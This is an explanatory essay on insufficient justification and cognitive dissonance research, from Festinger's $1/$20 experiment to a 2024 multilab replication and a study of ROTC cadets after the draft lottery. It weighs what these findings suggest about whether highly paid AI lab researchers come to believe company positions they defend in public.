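# Insufficient justification and the beliefs of highly paid AI lab researchers

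## What does insufficient justification theory say?

Insufficient justification is an idea from social psychology about what happens to people's beliefs after they argue for something they doubt. Leon Festinger, who published the theory behind it in 1957, expected that people with only a weak outside reason for speaking, such as a small payment, would come to believe what they had said, while people with a strong outside reason would mostly keep their original belief. In the best-known test, Stanford University students misled a stranger for either $1 or $20, and those who got $1 ended up closer to believing what they had told her.

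The idea is relevant to people who work at AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Suppose a very highly paid researcher publicly defends a company position that he or she partly doubts, such as that a new model is safe enough to release. The Stanford result suggests that the pay makes the researcher less likely to believe the position a year later, because someone with an obvious reason for saying a thing has less need to believe it. Most people would probably guess the opposite, since the money is a motive to find the position true. No known study has tested this on lab staff, so any claim about them is an inference from experiments on other people.

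### From a clash to a change of mind

Insufficient justification is part of a broader theory that Festinger called cognitive dissonance. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, written for general readers, Festinger (1962) explained that people learn to expect certain things to go together. When two things they know don't fit, such as that they are standing in the rain and that they are not getting wet, they feel discomfort and a pull to make them fit. "Cognitive" means only that the conflict is between things a person knows or thinks. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, in a teaching chapter also titled *Cognitive Dissonance*, count among these a person's opinions and beliefs about the world, themselves and their own behavior.

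Festinger compared the pull to hunger, except that a hungry person can nearly always find something to eat. Sometimes people can change neither their behavior nor their opinion, and then the discomfort can last a long time. He also pointed out that people's expectations differ, so the same situation can trouble one person and leave another at ease. A researcher who takes for granted that employees talk up their employer might feel little conflict in doing so.

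The prediction about pay comes from Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*. They imagine a person who privately believes X and has publicly said "not X", and reason as follows:

1. The person knows that he believes X and knows that he said "not X". People ordinarily say what they believe, so these two pieces of knowledge clash.
2. He also knows why he said it. Promised rewards, threatened punishments and other pressures are reasons that fit with having made the statement.
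3. His total dissonance depends on both. Call the sum of everything that clashes with the statement D, and the sum of everything that fits with it C. Total dissonance is then a function of D / (D + C).
4. One way to reduce the dissonance is to change the private opinion so that it matches the statement. More dissonance means a stronger push to do so, and therefore a bigger change of opinion.

Neither quantity has a unit, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the ratio. If D and C are both 10, the ratio D/(D + C) is 0.5. Raising C to 30 lowers it to 0.25. At 190 it is 0.05, and adding another 200 only lowers it to 0.025. The first increases in reward therefore remove most of the dissonance, and once the reasons for speaking far outweigh the reasons against, more money removes very little. Festinger and Carlsmith did not specify the function, so its exact shape is unknown, but if the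 ratio is roughly right, the difference between a large salary and an enormous one should matter much less than the difference between $1 and $20.

The theory predicts that people change their opinion most when the reward is just enough to get them to make a statement they disagree with. If the reward is smaller, they won't make the statement, so nothing they have said clashes with their view and no change is expected. As the reward rises above that minimum, dissonance declines, and so does the expected change of opinion. The minimum differs from person to person, which makes the prediction harder to apply outside a laboratory.

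Pay is also only one part of C. In the Stanford experiment, helping a scientific study gave every student who misled the stranger another reason to do so. D varies too. Festinger expected more dissonance the further a statement is from what the speaker believes. Changing one's mind is only one way to reduce dissonance. A speaker can also take the statement back, which is why Festinger restricted the prediction to statements that people cannot withdraw. Or he can exaggerate his reasons for making it, for instance by deciding that it served a very important cause.

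### One dollar or twenty

In 1953 the psychologist Herbert Kelman reported an early hint of the effect. A large reward changed people's opinions less than a smaller one, although he had expected the reverse. But as Festinger and Carlsmith noted, more people had complied when the reward was larger. The compliers in the two groups were therefore different sorts of people and also had different rewards, and no one could say which difference explained the result. A cleaner test needed a request that nearly everyone would accept for either reward.

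Seventy-one men from Stanford's introductory psychology course signed up for what they thought was a two-hour experiment on "Measures of Performance". Each man spent half an hour using one hand to put 12 spools on a tray, empty it and fill it again. He spent another half hour giving quarter turns to 48 square pegs, over and over. The experimenter sat by with a stopwatch and took notes. The purpose of all this was to give every man the same boring experience.

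The experimenter then told each man a false story about the study. He said that some participants came in knowing nothing, while others were first told that the tasks were great fun by a hired student who pretended to have just finished them. Acting embarrassed, he told the men in two of the three groups that the hired student couldn't come that day. He asked them to do the job instead and to stay on call in case it happened again. He offered some of them $1 and others $20, and paid them in advance.

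US consumer prices are between eleven and twelve times what they were in 1957, when the journal received the paper, so the $20 would be about $230 today and the $1 about $12. The $20 was a lot of money for a few minutes of conversation and a phone number, but far too little to change a student's life.

The stranger in the waiting room was an undergraduate working for the experimenters. When the participant praised the tasks, she said a friend had done them the week before and found them boring. Most of the men assured her that they were really very interesting. The control group never met her and just sat in the same room for four minutes before moving on.

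Finally, an interviewer who did not know which group a man belonged to asked him what he thought of the experiment. The course instructor had announced weeks earlier that the department was surveying students about the experiments they took part in, so the interview looked like somebody else's business and the men had little reason to keep up the act. Festinger and Carlsmith reported these averages for the 20 men they kept in each group:

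| Question | Scale | Control | $1 | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable were the tasks? | −5 to +5 | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Would you take part in something similar? | −5 to +5 | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |
| How scientifically important was it? | 0 to 10 | 5.60 | 6.45 | 5.18 |
| How much did you learn about your abilities? | 0 to 10 | 3.08 | 2.80 | 3.15 |

The enjoyment question matters most because enjoyment was what the men had vouched for. The $1 group rated the tasks as much more enjoyable than the control group did (t = 2.48, significant at the .02 level) and than the $20 group did (t = 2.22, at the .03 level). Here t is the gap between two averages relative to the scatter in the answers. The $20 group's ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those of the control group, who had misled nobody, so the larger payment left the men's opinion of the tasks about where it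 would have been anyway.

The other questions gave weaker evidence. Willingness to take part again followed the same pattern, with gaps about as large, but the answers varied so much that the $1 group differed from the controls only at the .08 level and from the $20 group at the .15 level. The men also rated the experiment's scientific importance, because inflating it would be another way to feel better about the lie. The $1 group rated it highest, and differed from the $20 group at the .08 level, but hardly at all from the controls (t = 1.21). Festinger and Carlsmith expected no differences in how much the men had learned, which had nothing to do with the lie, and they found none.

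They also checked whether the $1 men had talked themselves into liking the task by trying harder and thinking up more good things to say about it. A hidden recorder had captured the conversations, and two raters who did not know which group each man was in scored how positive and how persuasive he had been. The $20 men scored slightly higher on all five measures, so a better sales pitch does not explain the $1 group's change in opinion.

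### The eleven who dropped out of the count

Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the data from 11 of the 71 men. Five had suspected that the payment was the real point of the study. Two told the young woman that the experimenters had hired them and that the experiment was boring. One asked for her phone number so he could call and explain, and wanted to wait until she had finished. Three refused the money and the job.

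Seven of these men came from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. This is a little worrying, since the men who balked are presumably the ones who would have gone on calling the tasks dull. If all 11 had rated the tasks exactly as the control group did, the $1 average would fall from +1.35 to about +0.9 and the $20 average would barely move, so the gap between the two groups would shrink from 1.4 points to 1.0.

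Someone who would not defend a company's position at any salary may never take a job at a lab, or may leave it. A survey of current staff would miss that person, just as the Stanford averages leave out the three students who refused.

The experiment is also small. Heino (2016), in *The legacy of social psychology*, calculated that groups of 20 give an 80% chance of detecting a huge difference of 0.9 standard deviations, but only a 50% chance of detecting one of 0.64. The reported t statistic implies a difference of about 0.7 between the $1 and $20 groups. Even if the true effect were that large, an exact repeat would miss it roughly 40% of the time. Heino estimates that the evidence should move someone who was 50% sure of the effect to about 75%, which is a useful but modest increase for one of the most famous experiments in psychology.

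Heino also found that a quarter of the averages in the results table, including 3.08, 5.18 and −0.62, are impossible if all the ratings were whole numbers, because 20 whole-number ratings must average to a multiple of 0.05. Heino suspected careless reporting or misstated group sizes. The explanation may be more innocent, since one man in a group answering with a half point would produce any of those three figures. All three enjoyment averages pass the check.

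An older piece of evidence for dissonance theory has held up less well. *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger and two colleagues, described a group that expected a flood and a rescue by flying saucers, then believed more strongly when neither came. Kelly (2025) reports in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* that the leader recanted, the group dissolved and its attempts to win converts stopped. The $1 and $20 experiment doesn't depend on the book's account, but it does need independent support.

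### Cohen's essay writers

Two sums of money can't show much about how opinion change varies with payment, and $20 might have been peculiar in some way, such as striking the students as a bribe. In a study published in 1962, Arthur Cohen paid Yale students $10, $5, $1 or 50 cents to write an essay against their own opinion, and then gave them an unsigned questionnaire on the issue. Festinger, who described the study the same year, reported that the less the students were paid, the further their opinions moved toward what they had written.

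This is better evidence for the theory than another $1 and $20 comparison would have been, because the students argued about an issue instead of lying about spools, and the effect appeared in steps across pay levels. Festinger's account gives the ordering without significance tests, so it is hard to say how reliable each step is. The $10 group ended up slightly more attached to their original opinion than students who had written no essay. The ratio D / (D + C) can't explain this, because it never falls below zero. The difference may be chance, but if it isn't, high pay can do more than remove the pressure to change one's mind.

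Psychologists now usually call this kind of experiment induced compliance. They lead people to say or do something against their own view and then measure that view. The largest recent example, described by Buttlar and colleagues, had almost 5,000 participants in 19 countries, and students who wrote an essay against their own opinion shifted toward the essay's position. But the researchers varied how free the students were to refuse, not how much they were paid, so the study doesn't show whether a small sum works better than a large one. Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967), in *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude in attitude change*, found that lower pay produced more change when people felt free to refuse, and higher pay produced more change when they did not.

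### Saying what one doubts and saying what one believes

Everything so far concerns counter-attitudinal advocacy, which means arguing against what one believes. Pro-attitudinal advocacy is arguing for what one already believes, and here the theory has nothing to work with. If a person believes X and says X, nothing clashes, so D is zero. Then D / (D + C) is zero as well, whatever the pay. (Pay may still affect the conviction of people who already believe, but that would have to happen by some other route.)

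Woodyard (1972), *Self-perception, dissonance, and premanipulation attitudes*, shows the difference fairly directly, although it involved no payments. Woodyard asked University of Windsor students to write the most persuasive essay they could against abolishing university fees, and told them they were free to leave. Twenty strongly favored abolition. Another 20 were near the middle of the nine-point scale, and on average already leaned slightly toward the essay's side. The strong supporters moved 1.70 points toward the essay's position, compared with 0.40 for similar students who wrote nothing. The middle group moved 0.30 points away from it, which was no real change. Woodyard conceded that students at the end of a scale have little room to move except inward, but the comparison with the non-writers suggests this explains only part of the shift.

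This limits the theory a good deal for lab staff. It doesn't apply to researchers who sincerely think the company is doing the right thing and say so, however much they earn. Many cases will be mixed. Someone might believe that a lab's safety research is excellent but doubt that it is enough to justify the next model. That person would feel dissonance when defending the next model but not when praising the research. The theory therefore has to be applied to each statement separately, and this requires knowing what the speaker believed beforehand, which outsiders usually don't.

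### A first prediction for the labs

Suppose two researchers doubt the same company position, feel free to keep quiet, and defend it in public anyway. One is paid a modest salary and the other a fortune. On a simple reading of the theory, the modestly paid researcher should drift toward believing the position, because they have few outside reasons for having spoken. The very highly paid one can think "I said it because of the job" and should go on doubting it. High lab pay would then help researchers keep their private judgment even when it buys their public support.

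That prediction is provisional, and it compares only people who have already spoken against their own view. It does not imply that highly paid researchers are skeptics or that their beliefs are accurate, because the $20 students only kept the opinion they would have had anyway. It also extends a finding about a single conversation, measured minutes later, to people who may repeat a position for years. And it assumes that discomfort drives the change, whereas the psychologist Daryl Bem explained the same ratings by proposing that people infer their opinions from their own behavior.

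The comparison between the experiment and the researcher is probably weakest when it comes to the money. The experimenter at Stanford offered $20 for one particular lie and handed it over just before the student told it, so the student almost certainly knew what it was for. A salary isn't payment for a particular statement. If the researcher would have earned the same for saying nothing, the pay may not count as a reason for speaking. It would then add little or nothing to C, and the theory would predict that a highly paid researcher changes his or her mind about as much as one on a modest salary.

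## When does higher pay produce less belief change, and when more?

The idea that small payments change minds more than large ones soon had a serious competitor in incentive theory, defended by psychologists such as Irving Janis and Alan Elms. It holds that people persuade themselves by thinking up arguments, and that higher pay makes them do this better. Schlenker, Leary and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Presentational Analysis of the Effects of Incentives on Attitude Change*, explain that in this theory money both motivates people to argue well and rewards them for having argued. Both effects should increase belief. On this view, a highly paid researcher who has to defend a doubtful release would work hard on the case and end up convinced by it.

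### Better pay, better arguments

The early evidence for incentive theory was fairly thin. In 1965 Janis and Gilmore offered students $1 or $20 for a short essay against their own view. Schlenker and colleagues report that the $20 students moved further toward the essay's position, but the difference was significant only at the .10 level, and the large payment made them suspicious. The same year, Elms and Janis asked students to argue for sending Americans to universities in the Soviet Union for four years of college. Higher pay produced more change when the interviewer claimed to work for the US State Department, but not when he claimed to work for the Soviet embassy.

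The Stanford recordings are awkward for incentive theory too, since the better-paid men argued slightly better but believed less of what they had said.

In *When dissonance fails* (1965), Milton Rosenberg attributed the results of the dissonance experiments to "evaluation apprehension", a participant's worry about how the psychologist will judge him. Someone offered a surprisingly large sum for a few minutes of writing may suspect a test of whether he can be bought, which he can pass by sticking to his original opinion. The best-paid participants would then change their opinions least, for reasons unrelated to dissonance.

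Rosenberg therefore ran an altered version of Cohen's essay study at Ohio State University. One experimenter paid for the essay and another measured the students' attitudes, so that the two tasks looked unrelated. Attitudes moved further toward the essay as the payment rose, the opposite of what Cohen's study and the Stanford experiment had found, and a related attitude moved as well. Rosenberg's criticism seems to fit Cohen's study better than the Stanford experiment, in which the interviewer already appeared to be working on somebody else's survey.

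### Freedom to refuse

Linder, Cooper and Jones thought Rosenberg got his result because his students had agreed to help the second researcher before they heard about the money, and by then were no longer really free to say no. They ran two experiments that varied both the pay and the freedom to refuse.

In one experiment, students wrote in favor of a ban on speakers. Some could refuse after hearing about the pay, and others simply got the assignment. In the other experiment the essay defended *in loco parentis*, the principle that a university may act as a parent toward its students. Here the comparison group followed Rosenberg's procedure and committed themselves first. Each combination of pay and freedom had only about ten students. Linder, Cooper and Jones obtained these averages on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more agreement with the essay:

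| Essay and conditions | 50 cents | $2.50 | Wrote no essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker ban, free to refuse | 2.96 | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| Speaker ban, no choice | 1.66 | 2.34 | 1.71 |
| *In loco parentis*, free to refuse | 3.64 | 2.72 | 2.56 |
| *In loco parentis*, committed beforehand | 2.68 | 3.46 | 2.56 |

When students could refuse, the 50-cent group averaged more than a point above those who wrote nothing, while the $2.50 group hardly differed from them. The higher payment produced the bigger shift when students couldn't refuse. This reversal appeared with two issues, which makes it more believable than a single result from groups of ten students would be. Every average is below the middle of the scale, so even the group that moved most had only become less opposed.

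The sums were also tiny. In today's money, $2.50 is about $25, and nothing in the table compares a comfortable salary with a fortune.

### Lying to someone's face

The kind of statement matters as well as the freedom to refuse. Carlsmith, Collins and Helmreich (1966), in *Studies in Forced Compliance: I*, gave male high school students a dull task and paid them 50 cents, $1.50 or $5 to call it fun. Half of them said this to a young woman who was supposedly the next participant, and the smallest payment changed their beliefs most, as at Stanford. The other half wrote it in an anonymous essay, and the largest payment changed their beliefs most.

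The researchers' explanation was that listing arguments for a position doesn't have to conflict with rejecting it. Students often do this, and may take it as a sign of an open mind. Rosenberg answered that writing an essay takes more thinking and rehearsing than telling a simple lie, so the essay writers had more chance to persuade themselves. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations because the essay differed from the lie in several ways.

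In *Studies in Forced Compliance*, Helmreich and Collins (1968) varied how publicly speakers were tied to the same speaking task. The speakers were 66 men at the University of Texas who strongly opposed government limits on family size. Each was paid 50 cents or $2.50 to record a statement supporting such limits. Some made an anonymous audio tape. Others gave their name, hometown and major on a video for a psychology class, and agreed to tell nobody their real views until the end of the semester. A middle group made the same video but also recorded an explanation that the class would see afterwards.

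On video, the lower payment produced more change, whether or not the speaker could explain himself later. On the anonymous tape, the higher payment produced slightly more change, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The men who were paid 50 cents for a video and could not explain themselves later started close to the unfavorable end of a 31-point scale and ended up about 4 points on the favorable side of neutral.

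This is probably the pay experiment closest to a researcher giving a recorded talk under their own name. Taken at face value, the results suggest that high pay does not reduce a public speaker's doubts. In the same week, that researcher could also do anonymous work, such as drafting an unsigned company blog post, which is closer to the essays in which higher pay produced more belief.

The effect is almost implausibly large, though. The reported statistics imply that pay made a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations among the men who had to stand by their video, with 11 men in each group. Helmreich and Collins also mention that five earlier attempts to produce the effect with public essays failed.

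### Four requirements and a public talk

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, several researchers came to think that the effect of pay depended on whether the speaker felt responsible for doing harm. Collins and Hoyt argued for this in 1972, and Calder, Ross and Insko tested it directly in *Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution* (1973). They had 108 women tell a waiting participant that a dull task was interesting, and varied the pay, the freedom to refuse and whether the lie had bad consequences. When the lie had no bad consequences, pay made no clear difference. When it did harm, lower pay produced more change among women who could refuse, and higher pay produced more change among those who could not.

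Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio used such findings to revise dissonance theory in 1984. They argued that people feel dissonance when they are responsible for causing something they didn't want, and not from inconsistency alone. Low pay should therefore change a speaker's mind more than high pay only if the speaker is committed to the statement, was free to refuse, could foresee its results, and expects those results to be harmful. A researcher's public talk for a lab meets some of these conditions better than others.

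**Commitment** means that the speaker can't easily take the statement back. In a 1960 experiment by Davis and Jones, people who expected a chance to retract did not change their attitudes. A talk that anyone can watch online is very hard to take back. But higher pay may itself weaken commitment. In *A Test of a Model for Commitment*, Kiesler and Sakumura (1966) paid people different amounts to act in line with their beliefs, then exposed them to a strong opposing argument, which the better-paid people resisted less.

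**Choice** is harder to judge from outside. A researcher can probably decline an invitation to speak, but one whose job includes presenting new models may see no real choice. People also have a motive to feel less free than they were. In 2006 Gosling, Denizeau and Oberlé reported that students who had a chance to deny responsibility for an essay took it, and then did not change their attitudes. A researcher who says "The company decided, I only presented it" would likewise have no need to adopt the company's view.

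The requirement of **foreseeable results** comes from experiments in the 1970s. Students didn't change their minds if they thought nobody would read their essay and learned only later that a policy committee would. A researcher can foresee that listeners may believe the talk. But if someone discovers a dangerous flaw months after an honest talk, the revised theory predicts that the researcher will feel no dissonance about having vouched for the model.

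**Harm** depends on what the speaker thinks is at stake and whether anyone is likely to be persuaded. Cooper and Worchel repeated the Stanford experiment in 1970 and found the effect of low pay only when the listener seemed to believe the lie. In a thesis at Michigan State University, Edward Bodaken found more attitude change in students who wrote for an uncommitted audience than for a committed one. By this reasoning, a researcher who fears that a model is unsafe has more dissonance to resolve after reassuring undecided legislators than after addressing colleagues who have already made up their minds. Exaggerating a benchmark result would create less dissonance, since the speaker may think it harms nobody.

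The harm requirement is the most disputed. In 1996, Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues reported attitude change without harmful consequences, although their experiments had only about 20 people each. Every added requirement also moves the theory further from the original. Greenwald and Ronis had already observed in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance* (1978) that revised versions no longer covered some of Festinger's own examples and might amount to a different theory. A harm requirement, for instance, excludes his example of a man who stands in the rain and stays dry.

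### When the payment looks like a bribe

The experiments so far compare low pay with moderately high pay. Pay so high that it seems improper may reverse the effect. Schlenker and colleagues describe a 1974 study by Gerard, Conolley and Wilhelmy that covered a wider range of payments. People changed their attitudes less as pay rose from too little to enough, then more as it rose from enough to too much.

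Schlenker and colleagues think this has to do with appearances, because someone who accepts a suspiciously large sum for saying what he doesn't believe looks as though he sold out. If others don't know what he thought beforehand, voicing strong disagreement amounts to admitting that he spoke for the money, so it is safer to say that he half agreed all along. Rosenberg had supposed that such a person would protect himself by refusing to change his position, but that works only if everyone already knows what his position was.

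To test this, they paid students 50 cents or $2.50 to record a speech against wearing seat belts, supposedly for junior high school students to watch. Afterwards they told some speakers that observers behind a mirror were studying how behavior relates to moral values, and told the others that the observers were studying how behavior relates to opinions. Among speakers told about opinions, the 50-cent group agreed with the speech more than the $2.50 group did, averaging 5.8 to 3.5 on a 13-point scale. Among those told about moral values, the $2.50 group agreed more, averaging 5.2 to the 50-cent group's 3.6. Students who made no speech averaged 3.4.

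Incentive theory can't easily explain this, because all the speakers had finished arguing before they heard what the observers were studying. But only the drop from 5.8 to 3.5 was statistically reliable. The rise from 3.6 to 5.2 could well be chance, so the experiment is better evidence for the usual effect of low pay than for the idea that big payments reverse it.

If the reversal is real, it changes the prediction for the labs. Researchers with enormous pay packages may well meet people who suspect that the money has bought their opinions, and expressing sincere belief is an obvious way to answer them. A survey would then find more professed conviction among the best paid, at least where their earlier views were not on record. A questionnaire that somebody else will read is a poor way to find out whether they also believe it in private. No one has measured how high a lab salary must be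 before it starts to look like too much.

### The largest test

After the 1960s, most researchers stopped varying pay and instead varied participants' freedom to refuse. If a free choice makes people adjust their beliefs to what they have said, students who write an essay voluntarily should change their beliefs more than students who are told to write it. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues tested this with 4,898 students at 39 psychology laboratories in the 19-country experiment mentioned earlier (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). Outside experts approved the design and the main analyses before anyone collected data.

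At most sites, students read that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments in favor. They had up to five minutes to write. In the high-choice group, the experimenter reminded them that they could refuse, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. In the low-choice group, the experimenter told them to begin. A third group freely wrote about other topics for the committee to look into. The students believed the arguments would go straight to the people deciding on fees, so the harm was obvious and foreseeable.

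The students rated the fee rise from 1 to 9. Most had rated it at least a week earlier as well, which let the researchers measure change directly:

| Group | Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | Support for the policy afterwards | Change since the earlier rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued in favor, high choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued in favor, low choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

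Students in the high-choice group, who argued for the policy, ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favorable to it than students who wrote about something else. But having a choice made no detectable difference. The gap between high and low choice was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), so any effect of choice in this setting is very small. The results did not differ significantly between laboratories.

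It is also unclear from the study why the students' opinions changed. Those who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than those who wrote about other topics, as Festinger would expect. But among the students who had freely argued for it, the most uncomfortable ended up the least favorable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discomfort pushes people toward the new opinion. The order of the questions may matter, since the students rated their discomfort last. Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge that the students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons. This is the mechanism in incentive theory, though pay did not vary in this study.

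Arguing for the policy moved students by about half a point on a nine-point scale, compared with writing about other topics, and they remained strongly opposed. Giving a single talk would probably do little by itself to change the beliefs of a lab researcher who doubts its message.

### Were the low-choice students really unfree?

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the low-choice students felt moderately free. Their average rating of 4.44 is near the middle of the scale, so dissonance may have changed their minds too. In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalyzed the data by how free the students said they felt rather than by the instructions they had received. Among those who argued for the policy, only students who reported high freedom had shifted toward it.

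In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team. They found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice students had felt even freer, and the researchers in all nine had interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory. They also pointed out that Pauer and colleagues' finding is only a correlation. Students who detested the fee rise may have felt less free when they wrote in its favor and also been less likely to change their minds, without one causing the other.

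The two objections don't fit together very well. The instructions changed felt freedom by two points. If attitude change rises steadily with felt freedom, as Pauer and colleagues assume in their analysis, that difference should have produced at least a small gap between the groups, and it didn't. The Harmon-Joneses' objection works better if there is a threshold and a moderate sense of freedom is enough to reach it. This is possible, and it would suit the lab case, because few researchers are likely to feel less free than a student told by an experimenter to start writing. But nobody has established where such a threshold lies.

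The Harmon-Joneses also blamed the filler task that came before the essay, the length of the essays and the pandemic. The filler task is a weak excuse because, as Sleegers and colleagues remark, people are nearly always doing something beforehand, so an effect that a short task can wipe out would rarely show up in ordinary life. They conclude that this particular effect is weak or unreliable, but don't claim to have refuted dissonance theory.

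They also collected 104 induced-compliance essay studies in which researchers had varied choice. Excluding their own, the median study had 13.5 people per group, and none of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. None of these earlier studies had the 86 people per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology.

### Nobody has run the same test on pay

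In the replication, some laboratories gave students money, some gave course credit and some gave nothing, but the rewards were not assigned at random, so comparing them would mix up the effect of pay with differences between universities. No known large, preregistered experiment has varied the payment itself. The evidence that low pay changes minds more than high pay still comes mainly from experiments with about 10 to 20 people per group. With 11 per group, as in the Texas video study, researchers would detect an effect of typical size only about one time in six. When studies this small keep reporting clear results, others probably found nothing and were never published.

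The result on choice also makes the older findings harder to interpret. Linder, Cooper and Jones had argued that whether low or high pay produced more belief change depended on whether participants were free to refuse. If that freedom makes little difference, their explanation loses much of its support, and the conflict between Rosenberg and the dissonance researchers is unresolved again. The first prediction for the labs, that very high pay protects private doubts, is therefore much less certain than the fame of the $1 and $20 experiment suggests.

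In the replication, the high-choice students signed a form saying they would get their compensation or credit whether or not they wrote the arguments. In this respect, their reward was more like a lab researcher's salary than the Stanford payment was. It gave them no reason to argue for the fee rise, but their opinions still shifted a little.

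## What happened when the theory was tested on people in real jobs?

Jobs differ from these experiments in ways that could matter a lot. People do the same work for months or years, earn far more than $20, and can usually quit if they dislike the terms.

People ordinarily assume that better rewards make workers more satisfied, and in 1958 James March and Herbert Simon turned this assumption into a theory of organizations. In their theory, an organization offers its members inducements, such as pay, in exchange for contributions, such as effort. People are more satisfied the further the inducements exceed the contributions, and they tend to leave when the inducements fall short. Dissonance theory instead predicts that when people can't easily leave a job and the reward is too small to explain why they do it, they can ease the conflict by deciding that they like the work. They may even work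 harder, because effort makes it more plausible that they like it.

Psychologists first tested the theory on small laboratory tasks, with mixed results. In 1964 Karl Weick found that underpaid students rated a task more interesting than fairly paid students did, and also worked harder at it. Jonathan Freedman had earlier asked people to write random numbers for a project. Those who thought the project trivial liked the task more than those who thought it important, but they wrote no more numbers. In 1969 Thomas Cook led people to expect $1.75 for proofreading and then offered them 50 cents, $1.75 or $3.50. The underpaid group liked the work more at first but did it no better.

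Experimenters who followed people over time also had trouble making these attitude changes last. If the changes never last, insufficient justification could affect what a researcher thinks on the day of a talk but not what they think a year later.

### Cadets who joined to escape the draft

During the Vietnam War, many American students joined the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains army officers at universities, partly to avoid the draft. In December 1969 the government held a lottery that gave every birthday a number, which largely determined who would have to serve. Cadets with high numbers learned that they would not have been drafted anyway, so they lost a large part of their reward for being in ROTC. The lottery had selected these cadets at random.

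Staw (1973), in *The Attitudinal and Behavioral Consequences of Changing a Major Organizational Reward*, treated this as a natural experiment. He studied 550 male students in the ROTC programs at DePaul University, Loyola University of Chicago and the Urbana and Chicago Circle campuses of the University of Illinois. He sorted them into three groups based on official announcements about the draft. Men with draft numbers from 1 to 122 were most at risk, men with numbers 245 and above were safest, and nobody knew what would happen to those in between.

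The study only works if the cadets cared about avoiding the draft, and the evidence that they did is very good. They rated it as more important than any of seven other reasons for joining, including financial help and serving the country. The enrollment figures are more convincing than these ratings. Of 80 men who joined after learning their draft numbers, 51 were in the band most at risk and only 4 were in the safest one.

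Before the lottery, some cadets had signed a military contract that committed them to finish the program and then serve as reserve officers if the Army wanted them. To get out, they had to convince a board of officers that they had a medical problem, extreme hardship or a similar excuse. A cadet who had signed and then drew a safe number could probably have avoided the Army without the contract, but now he had to serve at least six months.

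The cadets' situation roughly met the four conditions that laboratory researchers had proposed for the effect of low pay. Staw did not directly measure how free the cadets had felt when they joined, but ROTC was only one of several ways to deal with the draft. President Nixon had also proposed the lottery six months before any of them signed up, so they could have anticipated it.

In the spring of 1971 Staw gave every class a questionnaire about ROTC. The instructors left the room, and he didn't mention draft numbers, which he worked out afterwards from the cadets' birth dates. Rosenberg had objected that well-paid students in the essay experiments were trying to show they couldn't be bought. That objection is hard to apply here, because nobody had just offered the cadets a suspicious sum, and they had no way of knowing that the questionnaire was connected to the lottery.

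| | Numbers 1–122 (most at risk) | 123–244 (uncertain) | 245–366 (safest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets without a contract who left | 44 of 128 (34.4%) | 45 of 103 (43.7%) | 72 of 115 (62.6%) |
| Bound cadets: satisfaction with eight aspects of ROTC (1 to 5) | 2.91 | 3.01 | 3.47 |
| Bound cadets: satisfaction with ROTC in general (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 3.21 | 3.46 |
| Bound cadets who answered | 29 | 19 | 26 |

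### Those who could leave

The cadets without a contract behaved as March and Simon would have expected. The less they needed ROTC, the more likely they were to leave, and the differences were statistically significant (p < .01).

The attitudes of the unbound cadets are much harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of 100 cadets like ROTC and half dislike it. If all 50 who dislike it leave, along with 13 who like it, the remaining 37 will all like it, even though nobody has changed his mind. Because so many men with safe draft numbers had left, Staw did not use these attitudes to test the theory.

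Almost any survey of AI lab staff would have the same problem. If researchers at a lab with modest pay believed in its plans more than researchers at a lab with very high pay did, insufficient justification could explain the difference, but so could doubters leaving the first lab for better-paid jobs.

### Those who could not

Among the bound cadets, the men who had lost the benefit were the most satisfied. They averaged 0.56 points more than the men most at risk from the draft on the eight-aspect measure, which used a five-point scale. Departures don't seem to explain this, because draft numbers made no detectable difference to how many bound cadets left at the three campuses that supplied these figures.

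It is less clear which men had changed. Those with uncertain numbers were close to the at-risk group on the eight-aspect measure, but closer to the safest group when asked about ROTC in general. Losing the benefit may have made some men more satisfied, or needing it may have made others less satisfied. An at-risk cadet had a good reason to put up with the drills and, like the students who got $20, no need to enjoy them. He may also have resented ROTC because leaving would expose him to the draft.

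The bound cadets with safe numbers also did better in their ROTC courses for a while. Staw combined grades and class rank into one measure with an average near zero:

| Semester | Most at risk | Uncertain | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lottery | −0.03 | −0.28 | +0.21 |
| Fall 1969, with the lottery partway through | −0.13 | −0.19 | +0.31 |
| Spring 1970 | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.36 |
| Fall 1970 | −0.01 | −0.12 | +0.14 |
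| Spring 1971 | −0.21 | −0.11 | +0.27 |

The clearest difference came in the spring of 1970, the first full semester after the lottery (p < .025). It had disappeared by the following fall. The gap between the safest and most at-risk groups widened somewhat in the last semester, but the change was not statistically reliable.

The first row of the table shows that the men who would later draw safe numbers were already ahead of the at-risk group before the lottery. Their lead was 0.24 then and 0.61 in the spring of 1970, so perhaps a third or more of the later gap was not caused by losing a reward. However, the records from before the lottery covered only 51 men, and the differences among them could easily be chance.

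Draft numbers had no effect on grades in other university courses among the cadets whose records Staw could obtain. This makes it less likely that men with safe numbers were just more relaxed and so did better at everything.

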